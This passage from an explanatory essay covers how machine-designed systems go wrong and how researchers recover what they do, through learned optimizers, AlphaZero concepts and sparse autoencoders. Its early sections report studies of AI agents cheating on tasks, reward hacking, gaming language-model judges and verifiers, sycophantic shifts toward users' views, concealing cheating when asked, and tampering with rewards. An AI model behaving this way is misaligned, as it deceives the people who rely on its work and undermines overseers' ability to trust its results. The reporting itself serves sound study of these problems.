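| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 20 | 62 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 70 | 90 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 90 | 95 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 100 | 98 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15 | 100 | 98 | 78 |

These agents rarely cheated when fixing software, the kind of task where cheating is best known. Perhaps their developers had trained them not to cheat there, and the training did not carry over to other work. Telling agents not to cheat often helped but did not reliably stop them.

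The newest models cheat less on at least one test. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security startup Gray Swan found cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 also had a rate of 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, compared with 11% on CheatBench, so the choice of test makes a considerable difference.

Training on scores seems to be part of the cause. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to Zhao and colleagues, Thaman found that reinforcement learning raised the rate of such exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

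### Goals that nobody can measure

Sometimes no better measure is available. If the lender refuses somebody who would have repaid, its records won't show the mistake. It can train its model only on people who received loans, so the objective never penalises a wrongful refusal.

For tasks with no simple test of success, developers often use a person or another model as the judge. Training then rewards whatever the judge approves of. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent whose training score depended partly on a language model's judgment. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which led the judge to accept them by mistake. Once the developers noticed this, they fixed it by adding a check on the style of the answers.

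Human approval has a similar weakness, since people may prefer answers that agree with them. Phan and colleagues measured how much models adjust their answers to agree with users. They asked models to estimate the probability of an event, with and without a hint about what the user believed or stood to gain. If an estimate rises from 60% to 64% when the user expects the event to happen, it has moved 10% of the way to certainty. By this measure, the nine models' estimates moved between 9% and 35% of the way towards the user's view.

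A checker that tests only the final answer cannot reliably judge the reasoning behind it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) examines problems in which a model should find a general rule that explains some examples. Models trained with automatic checking sometimes satisfied the checker without finding one.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that cheating is especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, as in AI safety research. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal whether they had cheated.

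### When the outer loop has the fault

A fault in an outer loop's objective can affect every system that learns by the resulting rule. Suppose the missed-payment and battery features tie in all thirty of the lender's countries. If each country's model settles the tie separately and at random, the phone update will affect about fifteen of them, and the chance that it affects all thirty is less than one in a billion.

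Now suppose that an outer loop chooses one update rule for every country, and that a rule favouring payment records ties with one favouring phone data. If the loop picks at random, the update has a 50% chance of affecting all thirty countries and a 50% chance of affecting none. The average damage is the same as before, but a worldwide failure is now quite likely. It would also be harder to notice beforehand, because no country would have a different model for comparison. Correcting one model would not help the others, and later models would have the same tendency until somebody changed the update rule.

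VeLO is a mild practical example. Its outer loop scored only the final loss, so anyone who stops training early may get a worse model than they expected. A learner could also optimize for a different objective, as in mesa-optimization, even if the outer objective had no flaws.

Habits from training can have a similar effect when a model meets new tasks. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every coding model tested searched for leaked answers to hard problems, even though Gui had made sure there were none. Gui believes the models learned to do this in training environments that did leak answers, but did not train any models to test this explanation. However, Phan and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models that had earned rewards for simple forms of gaming went on to tamper with the reward itself.

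### Broader tasks and hidden tests

An outer loop can use many tasks instead of one, but this helps only if the tasks don't all have the same fault. Suppose a trick works in three of the lender's thirty countries and costs one percentage point of accuracy in each of the others. It would have to gain more than nine points in each of those three to improve the average. This may partly explain why DiscoRL's rule improved when its training included more varied environments. But if all thirty countries use the same app, the battery feature will look good in all of them.

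Poudel and colleagues learned why varied conditions matter when an early rule did well deleting 12% of the cache but fell about 20 points behind existing methods at 25% and about 40 points behind at 83%. They redesigned the search around the harder setting, and their final rule beat the other methods they tested whenever it had to delete at least 75%. It still did worse at understanding long documents, which the search had not tested.

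Better tests can also remove a particular loophole. Counting the remaining entries was enough to exclude the programs that deleted nothing. Results were less consistent when Zhao and colleagues let agents see more demanding tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 for a database program, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. More tests seem to help when an agent could do the work but didn't have to, and not when the work is too difficult for it.

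Hidden tests may not be the best way to catch cheating either. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judge was very good at recognising clear cases of reward hacking, and that hidden tests added little. Hidden tests also lose some of their value if people use them repeatedly to choose between systems, because they then become part of the objective.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour people need. The lender could test both features on several kinds of phone, including some with new software, before choosing a feature. Somebody has to suspect that phones matter, but the lender need not lose any accuracy, since the missed-payment feature was just as accurate to begin with.

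The lender can't learn from any of these tests what refused applicants would have done. It could find out by lending to a random sample of the people its rule would refuse. If they resembled the past borrowers, 80 out of every 170 would default, and the average loan would lose about £2,100. A sample of 100 would cost around £209,000, roughly two-thirds of what the lender earns from 1,000 applicants under the rule.

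## Ways to recover what a machine-designed system does

The tests in the previous section show how a system behaves in the conditions tested. To predict what it will do in other conditions, people usually need some idea of how it works. Herrmann and Pallez worked out how one bin-packing program operates by comparing its choices with those of a known rule. Researchers have developed more systematic methods for trained networks.

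### Checking an explanation by changing the system

An explanation can fit everything a network has done so far and still be wrong. Researchers usually test an explanation by altering the part that supposedly produces a behaviour and checking whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

Suppose the lender's network has a signal h for missed payments that a steady job does not make up for, and another signal k that always has the same value as h. The network calculates

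score = 2 − 3h

and turns the score into a probability of repayment with the same formula as logistic regression. It never uses k. For an applicant with one missed payment and six months in the job, h and k are both 0.75, so the score is −0.25 and the probability is 0.44. An analyst searching the network for this concept would find it equally well in either signal. But setting h to zero raises the probability to 0.88, while setting k to zero leaves it at 0.44.

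The result isn't always this clear. If the network used whichever signal was larger, setting only one to zero would change nothing, and the analyst might conclude that neither mattered. An artificial value such as zero can also make a network do things it would never normally do. This is one reason to take the replacement value from a different input, as the chess experiment did with signals from an altered board.

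### The states where a learned optimizer settles

A learned optimizer with memory keeps a set of internal numbers, its *state*, and changes them at every step. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, studied how these numbers move. Their optimizers were recurrent networks that handled each weight x separately and received only its gradient g:

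new state = F(state, g)

new x = x + w · (new state)

Here F is the trained network, and w is a list of numbers that converts the state into a change in the weight.

The researchers trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks: linear regression, finding the lowest point of a curved valley, training a small neural network to separate two crescents of dots, and training another to read handwritten digits. Each learned optimizer achieved a lower average loss over the run than Adam and two other hand-designed rules, although the researchers had tried 2,500 settings for each of those three rules.

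The analysis went like this:

1. Find a *fixed point*, a state h* that the optimizer stays in when the gradient is zero, so that F(h*, 0) ≈ h*.
2. Near that point, replace F with a linear approximation: F(h, g) ≈ h* + J(h − h*) + b × g. The matrix J gives the effect of each number in the current state on each number in the next, and b gives the effect of the gradient.
3. Find the *eigenvectors* of J, which are directions in which J only stretches or shrinks the state. The factor for each direction is its *eigenvalue*, β.

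If v is the position along one of these directions, it changes according to

new v = βv + αg + constant

Apart from the constant, this is the standard formula for momentum, in which α is a learning rate and β sets how quickly the influence of old gradients fades. The researchers could therefore read the optimizer's memory directly from the eigenvalues.

A made-up optimizer with only one number in its state shows how a single formula can behave like several known techniques. Suppose that

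new h = tanh(0.9h + 0.1g)

and that x falls by the new h at each step. The function tanh hardly changes small numbers but never goes above 1 or below −1.

| What the optimizer receives | What it does | Hand-designed equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Small gradients | h is close to 0.9h + 0.1g, so the effect of a gradient fades by a tenth per step | Momentum |
| One gradient of 30, starting from h = 0 | x moves by about 1, not by 3 | *Clipping*, which limits the size of an update |
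| A long run of gradients of 5 | h settles near 0.85, where the next small gradient has only 58% of its usual effect | Smaller steps after large gradients |

The real optimizers had many more numbers in their states, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues found all of these behaviours in them. In the first three tasks, the state always settled at a single fixed point, and one or two eigenvalues accounted for the momentum. In the optimizer for handwritten digits, the state could settle anywhere along a line of fixed points, and the optimizer seemed to use momentum on several timescales.

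The most convincing check came from an optimizer for linear regression that performed exactly as well as momentum, a hand-designed rule. Its main eigenvalue matched the best setting for momentum. Running only the calculation along the direction corresponding to that eigenvalue, without the rest of the network, gave almost the same result as the full optimizer. With more training, the optimizer began to beat momentum, so momentum no longer fully explained how it worked.

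Clipping was common in the curved valley, where the slope can suddenly become very steep, and rare in linear regression. In the digits task, the optimizer went further than clipping by making smaller updates for very large gradients than for moderately large ones. This happened consistently across several random seeds, but the researchers don't know whether it helps.

Two of the optimizers had also learned a schedule of step sizes, although nothing in their input indicated how many steps had passed. Even when the gradient was zero, their states kept moving in directions that did not affect the weight but changed how strongly the optimizer would respond to the next gradient. The state served as a clock, and the step size first rose and then fell.

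Like Adam, the optimizers adapted to large gradients, but they used a new mechanism instead of a running average of the squared gradient. For the first three tasks, each constant gradient had its own fixed point, and together these points formed an S-shaped curve. Repeated large gradients pulled the state towards one end of the curve, where the optimizer took smaller steps.

The digits optimizer also used different step sizes for different layers. The researchers suspect that it distinguished between layers by the size of their gradients, but they did not intervene to test this, and they say another difference between the layers could be responsible.

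They also say they lack an overall picture of how the mechanisms work together. The experiments were small. The largest network these optimizers trained had 82,250 weights, and the runs lasted about 200 steps. VeLO, by comparison, trained models with hundreds of millions of weights and used many more kinds of information.

The extra inputs would probably be a bigger obstacle than the extra weights. To map the S-shaped curve, the researchers held the gradient at a range of values and found the fixed point for each. With 20 values per input, one input requires 20 searches, but covering every combination of eight inputs would require 20^8, or about 26 billion. An analyst could try a sample of combinations but might miss an important one. Researchers have a different kind of knowledge about the much larger DiscoRL, because they know which future events its predictions track.

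### Replacing a network with a formula

*Distillation* means training a second system to imitate the outputs of a first. In *symbolic distillation*, the second system is a formula. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, applied this to learned optimizers:

1. They ran a learned optimizer and recorded its recent inputs and its update at each step.
2. A search program made formulas out of basic operations such as addition, square roots and tanh.
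3. The program repeatedly altered the formulas and kept those that best reproduced the recorded updates.
4. It also scored each formula for complexity, so the researchers could choose between simpler formulas and more accurate ones.

One of their examples came from an LSTM optimizer that had learned to train small digit-reading networks:

update = 0.013 × e^(−0.835 × asinh(t)) × (erfc(sinh(g) + M) − 1)

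Here t is the step number, g is the current gradient, and M is a weighted sum of the tanh of each of the last 20 gradients.

Most of the formula is easy to interpret. The part before the last pair of brackets is a step size that shrinks over time, from 0.0062 at step 1 to 0.0011 at step 10 and 0.00016 at step 100. M works like momentum. The function erfc always gives a number between 0 and 2, which keeps the last part between −1 and 1, so a huge gradient can't cause a huge update. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found the same three techniques with a completely different method, which makes both results more believable.

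Zheng and colleagues also tried the method on rules they already knew. It recovered gradient descent exactly. For a version of momentum that keeps 60% of its old value at each step, the true weights on the latest five gradients are 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13, and the recovered ones were 1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12. But the recovered formula also applied an inverse hyperbolic sine to two older gradients, which momentum does not do. This hardly affected the fit (an R² of 0.97, where 1 is perfect). Someone who did not know the original rule could waste a lot of time trying to explain that function.

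A formula that fits well can still perform badly, so Zheng and colleagues used the formulas in place of the original optimizers to train a network slightly deeper than the one used in learning. For four of the optimizers, the loss was 0.08 to 0.12 with the original and 0.09 to 0.14 with the formula. For a fifth, it rose from 0.19 to 0.33. The formulas also need much less memory, so the researchers could tune one further on an image classifier with 23.5 million weights. The classifier reached 95.40% accuracy, compared with 95.31% for the best hand-designed setting in the same table.

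Symbolic distillation gets much harder as the number of inputs grows. Goldie and colleagues tried it on several learned components of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Learned component | Inputs | Result of symbolic distillation |
|---|---|---|
| LPO, which limits how far each update changes an agent's behaviour | 7 | The formula performed about as well as the network |
| A simple optimizer | 8 | The formulas struggled, and one produced invalid numbers in unfamiliar environments |
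| OPEN, an optimizer with many extra inputs | About 20 | The search settled on formulas that were almost constant, and they failed |
| LPG, with the 20 latest steps as input | 380 | Not attempted, because the search would have been too large |

The number of different kinds of input seems to matter more than the total, and the limit isn't exactly between seven and eight inputs. LPO's seven inputs are all calculated from the same two quantities, so its problem is smaller than it looks. Zheng and colleagues managed with 20 past gradients, probably because these are 20 readings of the same quantity and a formula can treat them all the same way. The simple optimizer was also a poor one to imitate, because in one of its two versions the network itself had failed to learn.

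Even when distillation works, the formula may be hard to understand. Goldie and colleagues found that the most accurate formula usually performed better than one chosen to balance accuracy and simplicity. But the accurate formulas tended to contain many constants that obscured what they did, so the researchers rated their interpretability as only medium. They gave a higher rating to algorithms written by a language model, because the model also explained them in plain words. Those algorithms were new, however, so reading them doesn't help anyone understand an existing network.

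### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

People have traditionally written update rules as formulas, so it is reasonable to look for a formula in a machine-designed one. Chess players think in concepts such as an exposed king or a strong bishop, so researchers looked for those concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Like Leela, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a hand-written search through possible moves.

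In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the network with probes like those from the Sokoban study. They used positions from 100,000 human games and more than 100 concepts, from whether a player is in check to how safe the king is. A program could calculate each concept, and many came from an older version of the chess program Stockfish, which evaluated positions with hand-written code. They trained a separate probe for every concept, at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

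The researchers also trained probes on the board itself and on an untrained network, to check whether the concepts were already easy to read there. Most probes did poorly until AlphaZero had completed about 32,000 of its million training steps. After that, many concepts quickly became readable. They were usually easier to read at each successive layer, up to about the tenth.

The researchers then fitted a simple formula to AlphaZero's forecasts of who would win, using only the difference between the two sides' counts of each kind of piece. After 128,000 training steps, the formula's weights were close to the values people teach beginners, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. Concepts such as king safety and mobility started to affect the forecasts later than piece counts did.

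Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached similar conclusions before seeing the other results, by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He found that the version from step 16,000 valued pieces only crudely, while the one from step 32,000 valued them well. The version from step 64,000 improved mainly in judging the king's safety. This agreement is useful because Kramnik judged the moves rather than the internal signals.

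The probes explain much less about the later layers. Late in training, some concepts became harder to read from those layers, including Stockfish's material score, which compares the pieces on each side. McGrath and colleagues also searched the signals for common patterns without using a list of concepts, but could not explain most of the patterns they found in later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reported something similar in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers represented concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers.

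Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. That may be right, but a weak probe result doesn't prove it. The network may still contain the concept in a form that the probe can't read, or it may have already used the concept and kept only the conclusion. A strong result doesn't prove that the network uses the concept, as the lender's signal k showed. McGrath and colleagues accept that their probes reveal correlations and not causes.

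An explanation of one trained version of AlphaZero may also not apply to another. In two of four training runs, AlphaZero gave one reply to the same three opening moves by White a probability of about 90%. In the other two, it strongly favored a different reply. Human experts consider the two replies about equally good, so this is another case where the choice depended on the training run rather than the objective.

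### Concepts that people did not already have

A probe can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) wanted to find concepts that chess players did not already know. They started with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because the disagreement might reflect something learned late in training.

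For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a *concept vector*, a list of weights on the network's signals that gives the preferred line a higher total at every step. Of all such lists, they wanted one whose weights were small and mostly zero. The following example has three signals and two steps.

| Step | Signals in the preferred line | Signals in the rejected line |
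|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, **5**, 1 | 4, **1**, 2 |
| 2 | 3, **6**, 4 | 1, **2**, 5 |

Only the second signal is higher in the preferred line at both steps, so the concept vector could be (0, 1, 0). One layer the researchers studied had 16,384 signals, and they also compared several rejected lines at once to avoid picking up coincidences.

This produced far too many candidates, most of them familiar or useless. The researchers filtered them in two ways:

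- **Can another system learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves for a concept, trained it on examples and tested it on new positions. It had to improve more than it would from studying random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Is it new?** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

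Fewer than 2 candidates in 100 therefore survived.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
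|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters' scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. This is encouraging, but no group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so we can't rule out that the later puzzles were easier by chance or that the grandmasters simply learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues consider the second possibility less likely with players this experienced, who already look for unusual ideas. They call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one.

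It is also hard to say exactly what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's new position weakened the black king's defences just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moved its queen to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king.

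Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but say it isn't clear exactly what the two examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept got none of four answers right beforehand and two of four afterward. People may therefore be able to learn to predict some of AlphaZero's moves before anyone can explain them, much as the people in the retina study learned to tell men's eyes from women's without knowing what the networks used.

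None of this shows that AlphaZero uses the concept vectors when it chooses a move. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, tests this more directly for known chess themes. The researchers strengthened a concept in the network's signals and checked whether AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. An improvement would show that the vector affects how AlphaZero plays. The same test is harder to set up for a new concept because no one has already sorted puzzles by it.

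### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Language models have too many signals to study one at a time, and because of superposition a single signal often mixes several features. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate them. It converts a layer's signals into a much longer list of entries, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the original signals from the list. Its objective is to keep this total low:

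(error in the rebuilt signals)² + λ × (sum of the entries)

The number λ sets how strongly training favours short descriptions. In the earlier example of superposition, a layer with two signals represented feature B as (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder could rebuild this with a single entry of 1 for B, or with an entry of 0.5 for "the first signal is negative" and another of 0.87 for "the second signal is positive". Both rebuild the signals perfectly, but the entries add up to 1 in the first case and 1.37 in the second, so training favours the single entry for B.

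An analyst then names each entry based on the text that activates it most strongly. *Circuit tracing* follows how these named features affect one another, from a model's input to its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used it on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model, with a prompt that called for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. To test this, they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

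This is good evidence for that one explanation, because a model that had memorised a link from Dallas to Austin would not be expected to output Sacramento. But the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful traces captured only part of what the model was doing.

One problem is that the autoencoder's objective doesn't measure how much a pattern affects the model's answers. Suppose a faint pattern contributes 0.1 to a layer's signals. Including it would reduce the squared error by at most 0.01, but with λ at 0.3 it would add 0.03 to the penalty, so the autoencoder leaves it out. The model may still rely on that pattern. The experiment with relabelled dogs and cats showed that image classifiers can use patterns too faint for people to see.

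In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers reported that simple probes were better than classifiers built from sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests to a language model when tested on unfamiliar data. A probe is trained to detect something specified in advance, so autoencoders may still be useful for finding things nobody has thought of. But the result suggests that their lists of features leave out or distort some of the information in the model.

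Critics also argue that these methods mainly find what is easy to name. "Texas" is a convenient feature because people already have the word and can recognise examples at once. Analysts may misname or ignore a feature that responds to an odd mixture of texts, and published explanations usually describe cases that worked. The retinal networks and the later layers of AlphaZero give this criticism some support, since much of what they use has no name yet.

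Researchers can measure how much an explanation leaves out by removing everything it doesn't mention. Suppose a model answers a set of yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers keep the parts of the network that the explanation covers and replace every other signal with its average. If accuracy falls to 70%, the explained parts provide half of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers should also test with questions that weren't used to develop the explanation, because a detailed enough explanation can be made to fit any small set of examples.

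## Whether automated design makes systems harder to understand

Mathematicians worked out the main pattern in AlphaEvolve's hypercube program within a few days, but after several years researchers can name only part of what the retinal networks use. There is a general argument for expecting automated design to produce mostly systems like those networks:

1. Search selects designs for performance, not for legibility.
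2. Most high-performing designs are hard for people to follow.
3. Human designers, by contrast, start from ideas they can state.
4. Tools for recovering an understanding afterwards don't keep pace.

The first two premises imply that a search will usually end with a design that is hard to understand. Without the third premise, automated design might be no worse in this respect than ordinary design, and without the fourth, the difficulty might only be temporary.

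### What search selects for

The first premise is nearly true by definition when the score measures only performance. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its written solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible.

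OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports an experiment in which people were paid to judge whether a model's solutions were right, with 45 seconds for each. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training, and made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

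The model had started with a style learned from human-written maths. The reward neither penalised clear writing nor included any credit for keeping that style.

Even so, a search that ignores legibility can find legible designs if it tends to propose them. Suppose 1,000 designs reach the lender's target accuracy and only ten of them are legible. A search that picks one at random has a 1% chance of finding a legible design. If it proposes each legible design 50 times as often as each of the others, the chance rises to about 34%. If the lender instead collects 300 random picks and chooses a legible one if there is any, the chance is 95%. The second premise could therefore be true of the designs that exist but not of the ones people end up using.

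*RL4RLA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searches for programs built only from standard matrix operations. The programs are meant to find the x that brings Ax as close as possible to b, where A and b are given. The researchers started with an easy problem of five equations and five unknowns, then made it harder in stages. At each stage, the search had to add one new part to its existing program.

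| Change to the problem | Why the old program is no longer good enough | What the search adds |
|---|---|---|
| Many more equations than unknowns | Its simple update needs equal numbers of each | Gradient descent on the squared error |
| 10,000 equations, with some directions much steeper than others | Gradient descent becomes very slow | A calculation that evens out the steepness |
| A higher charge for computation | That calculation costs too much | The same calculation on a small random compression of A |
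| No change | Every step still uses all the equations | Steps that use a random sample of equations |
| A few equations matter much more than the rest | A plain random sample often misses them | Sampling that favours large rows of A |

Anyone who has followed the stages can explain why each part is there. But Xiong and colleagues already knew which difficulties lead to which parts, and the search found methods that people had already invented. Their work is good evidence that a search can be kept understandable, but much weaker evidence that this is possible when the search finds something new.

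Xiong and colleagues object that searches based on language models favour code similar to the models' training data, and so may miss unusual combinations. The same bias is probably a large part of why people can read the resulting code.

### Five ways to produce a learning rule

Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of producing the learned parts of reinforcement-learning algorithms. In *black-box learning*, an outer loop trains a neural network to serve as the rule. The network can then be distilled into another network of the same size, into a smaller one, or into a formula. The last method asks a language model to propose rules as code, starting from a rule that people designed. The researchers summarised the methods like this:

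| Method | Trial runs needed | Time to produce the rule | Speed of the rule | Interpretability | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | Many | Slow | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Distillation, same size | No extra | Slow | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Distillation, smaller | No extra | Medium | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Distillation into a formula | No extra | Medium to slow | Fast | Medium | Bad |
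| Language-model proposals | Few | Fast | Fast | Good | Medium |

Scalability here means handling many inputs and long training runs. The method that scaled best was among the least interpretable, as we would expect from the second premise.

The performance results are more mixed. For LPO, which limits how far each update changes an agent's behaviour, the language model's rules were the worst in the environments used to develop them and the best in new ones. For a simple optimizer with eight inputs, they were by far the best in both. The results for OPEN, an optimizer with many more inputs, depended on the version. The language model failed badly against a version without memory, and many of its programs produced errors. Its rule did better than a version with memory in new environments, but that rule was very close to Adam and used a learning rate tuned for each environment. Goldie and colleagues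 could not try the method on LPG because they had no suitable published algorithm for the language model to start from.

So the readable rules often did better in unfamiliar conditions, as long as the problem had few inputs or somebody had already designed a good rule for it. Goldie and colleagues conclude that black-box learning is practically the only option when a rule needs many inputs. They used o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, and produced each learned rule only once. Current models are much stronger, so language models can probably handle more inputs now.

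The interpretability column needs more caution than the others. The researchers say they judged it subjectively, and their high rating for the language model's rules partly reflects its plain-word explanations, which makes it closer to a rating of how readable the rules are than of how legible they are. The two can differ greatly, as a short bin-packing program found by search had already shown.

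### Accuracy without opacity

The best-known objection to the second premise comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who called the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argued that when the data are structured and the features are meaningful, as in most lending or criminal-justice records, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones once the data are properly prepared.

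One of Rudin's examples is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some American courts use. A defendant could check it in a few seconds and dispute it if the number of offences was wrong.

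Rudin also gave a reason to expect such models to exist. A larger and more varied set of equally accurate models for a dataset is more likely to include a simple one. An objective that many models satisfy equally well can therefore be an advantage, but somebody has to look for the simple model. Finding the best short list of rules can take far more computation than training a complex model, and a company that sells predictions from a secret model has little reason to pay for it.

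The argument is strongest for tables like the lender's. A carefully built scorecard came within one or two per cent of newer models, and a two-number rule did slightly better than both of the bin-packing programs that search had found. The argument is much weaker for photographs and recordings, where a single pixel means nothing. The first successful deep network in the ImageNet contest cut the error by almost ten percentage points, and nobody has matched the best retinal networks using named features. Rudin's group has made some progress with image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, but a person still has to work out what the two parts have in common.

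The second premise seems to be roughly right for raw data and often wrong for well-organised data.

### Whether capable systems converge

Another objection is that hard-to-follow designs may become less common as systems improve. If there are only a few good ways to represent the world, capable systems should arrive at similar ones, perhaps including those that people use.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. To test it, they took about 1,000 pictures with captions. For each pair, they found the ten other pictures that a vision network represented most like its picture and the ten other captions that a language model represented most like its caption, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists.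 The overlap was greater for better language models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 means weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

Later tests point in both directions:

- **For:** In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues built a system that translates one text model's internal representation of a sentence into another model's, without ever having seen the same sentence represented by both. This would hardly be possible unless the two models arranged sentences in a similar way. All of the models read text, however, so it says less about different kinds of data.
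- **Partly against:** In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when there is no real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.
- **Against human-like representations:** Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues reported in 2025 that vision networks do not organise concepts from specific to general as people do. When they trained the networks to match human judgements of similarity, the networks also did better on several other tasks. So a more human-like representation was available and useful, but ordinary training had not found it.

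Researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstractions hypothesis* gives a reason why people's concepts might be among the shared ones. A gas contains a vast number of molecules, but someone a few metres away can predict nearly everything that matters about it from its temperature and pressure. Any efficient learner should therefore learn to use something like temperature.

In 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell set out mathematical conditions under which one learner's concepts must contain another's, at least approximately. Suppose two learners predict the tosses of a bent coin equally well, and one keeps track of the coin's bias. The bias accounts for everything the first thousand tosses reveal about the second thousand, and either thousand is enough to estimate it. If the other learner's concepts also account for everything the two sets of tosses share, those concepts must contain the bias, at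 least approximately. The proof doesn't show how many of the concepts people care about meet the conditions, or that a network will store those concepts in a form anyone can find.

Networks can also converge on the same patterns without those patterns being legible to people. An image altered to fool one network will often fool others with different designs, which suggests that they share some of the faint patterns that people cannot see. If every retinal network relied on the same cue, ophthalmologists would still not know what it was, but they would have to work it out only once.

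### Whether human designers know why their methods work

The third premise is true in the sense that a person who invents a method can nearly always say what the idea was, but that idea may not be why the method works.

PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that people designed in 2017, is a mild example. Its designers wanted to stop an agent from changing its behaviour too much in one update. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and let A be how much better than expected the action turned out. PPO in effect rewards r × A, minus a penalty:

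penalty = max(0, (r − r limited to between 0.8 and 1.2) × A)

If A is 2 and an update raises r to 1.5, the gain is 3 and the penalty is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which leaves 2.4. An update that stopped at r = 1.2 would also earn 2.4, so the agent gets no benefit from raising r past 1.2.

A theory that explains why algorithms like PPO should keep improving came years after PPO itself. As Goldie and colleagues explain, the theory, called *mirror learning*, gives guarantees to any algorithm whose penalty is never negative, is zero when behaviour doesn't change, and is flat at that point. PPO's penalty meets all three conditions, because it is zero whenever r is between 0.8 and 1.2. LPO replaces this penalty with a neural network, which its designers built to satisfy the theory. So people had a better guarantee for the machine-designed rule when it was introduced than they'd had for the hand-designed one.

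Sometimes the stated idea turns out to be wrong. In 2015, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced *batch normalization*, which rescales the signals in each layer of a network during training. They said it worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. Three years later, when a large share of image networks used the method, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added random noise after the rescaling, which made those distributions less stable than in an ordinary network. Training was still almost as fast as with batch normalization alone. They proposed instead that the method works by making the loss change more smoothly as the weights change.

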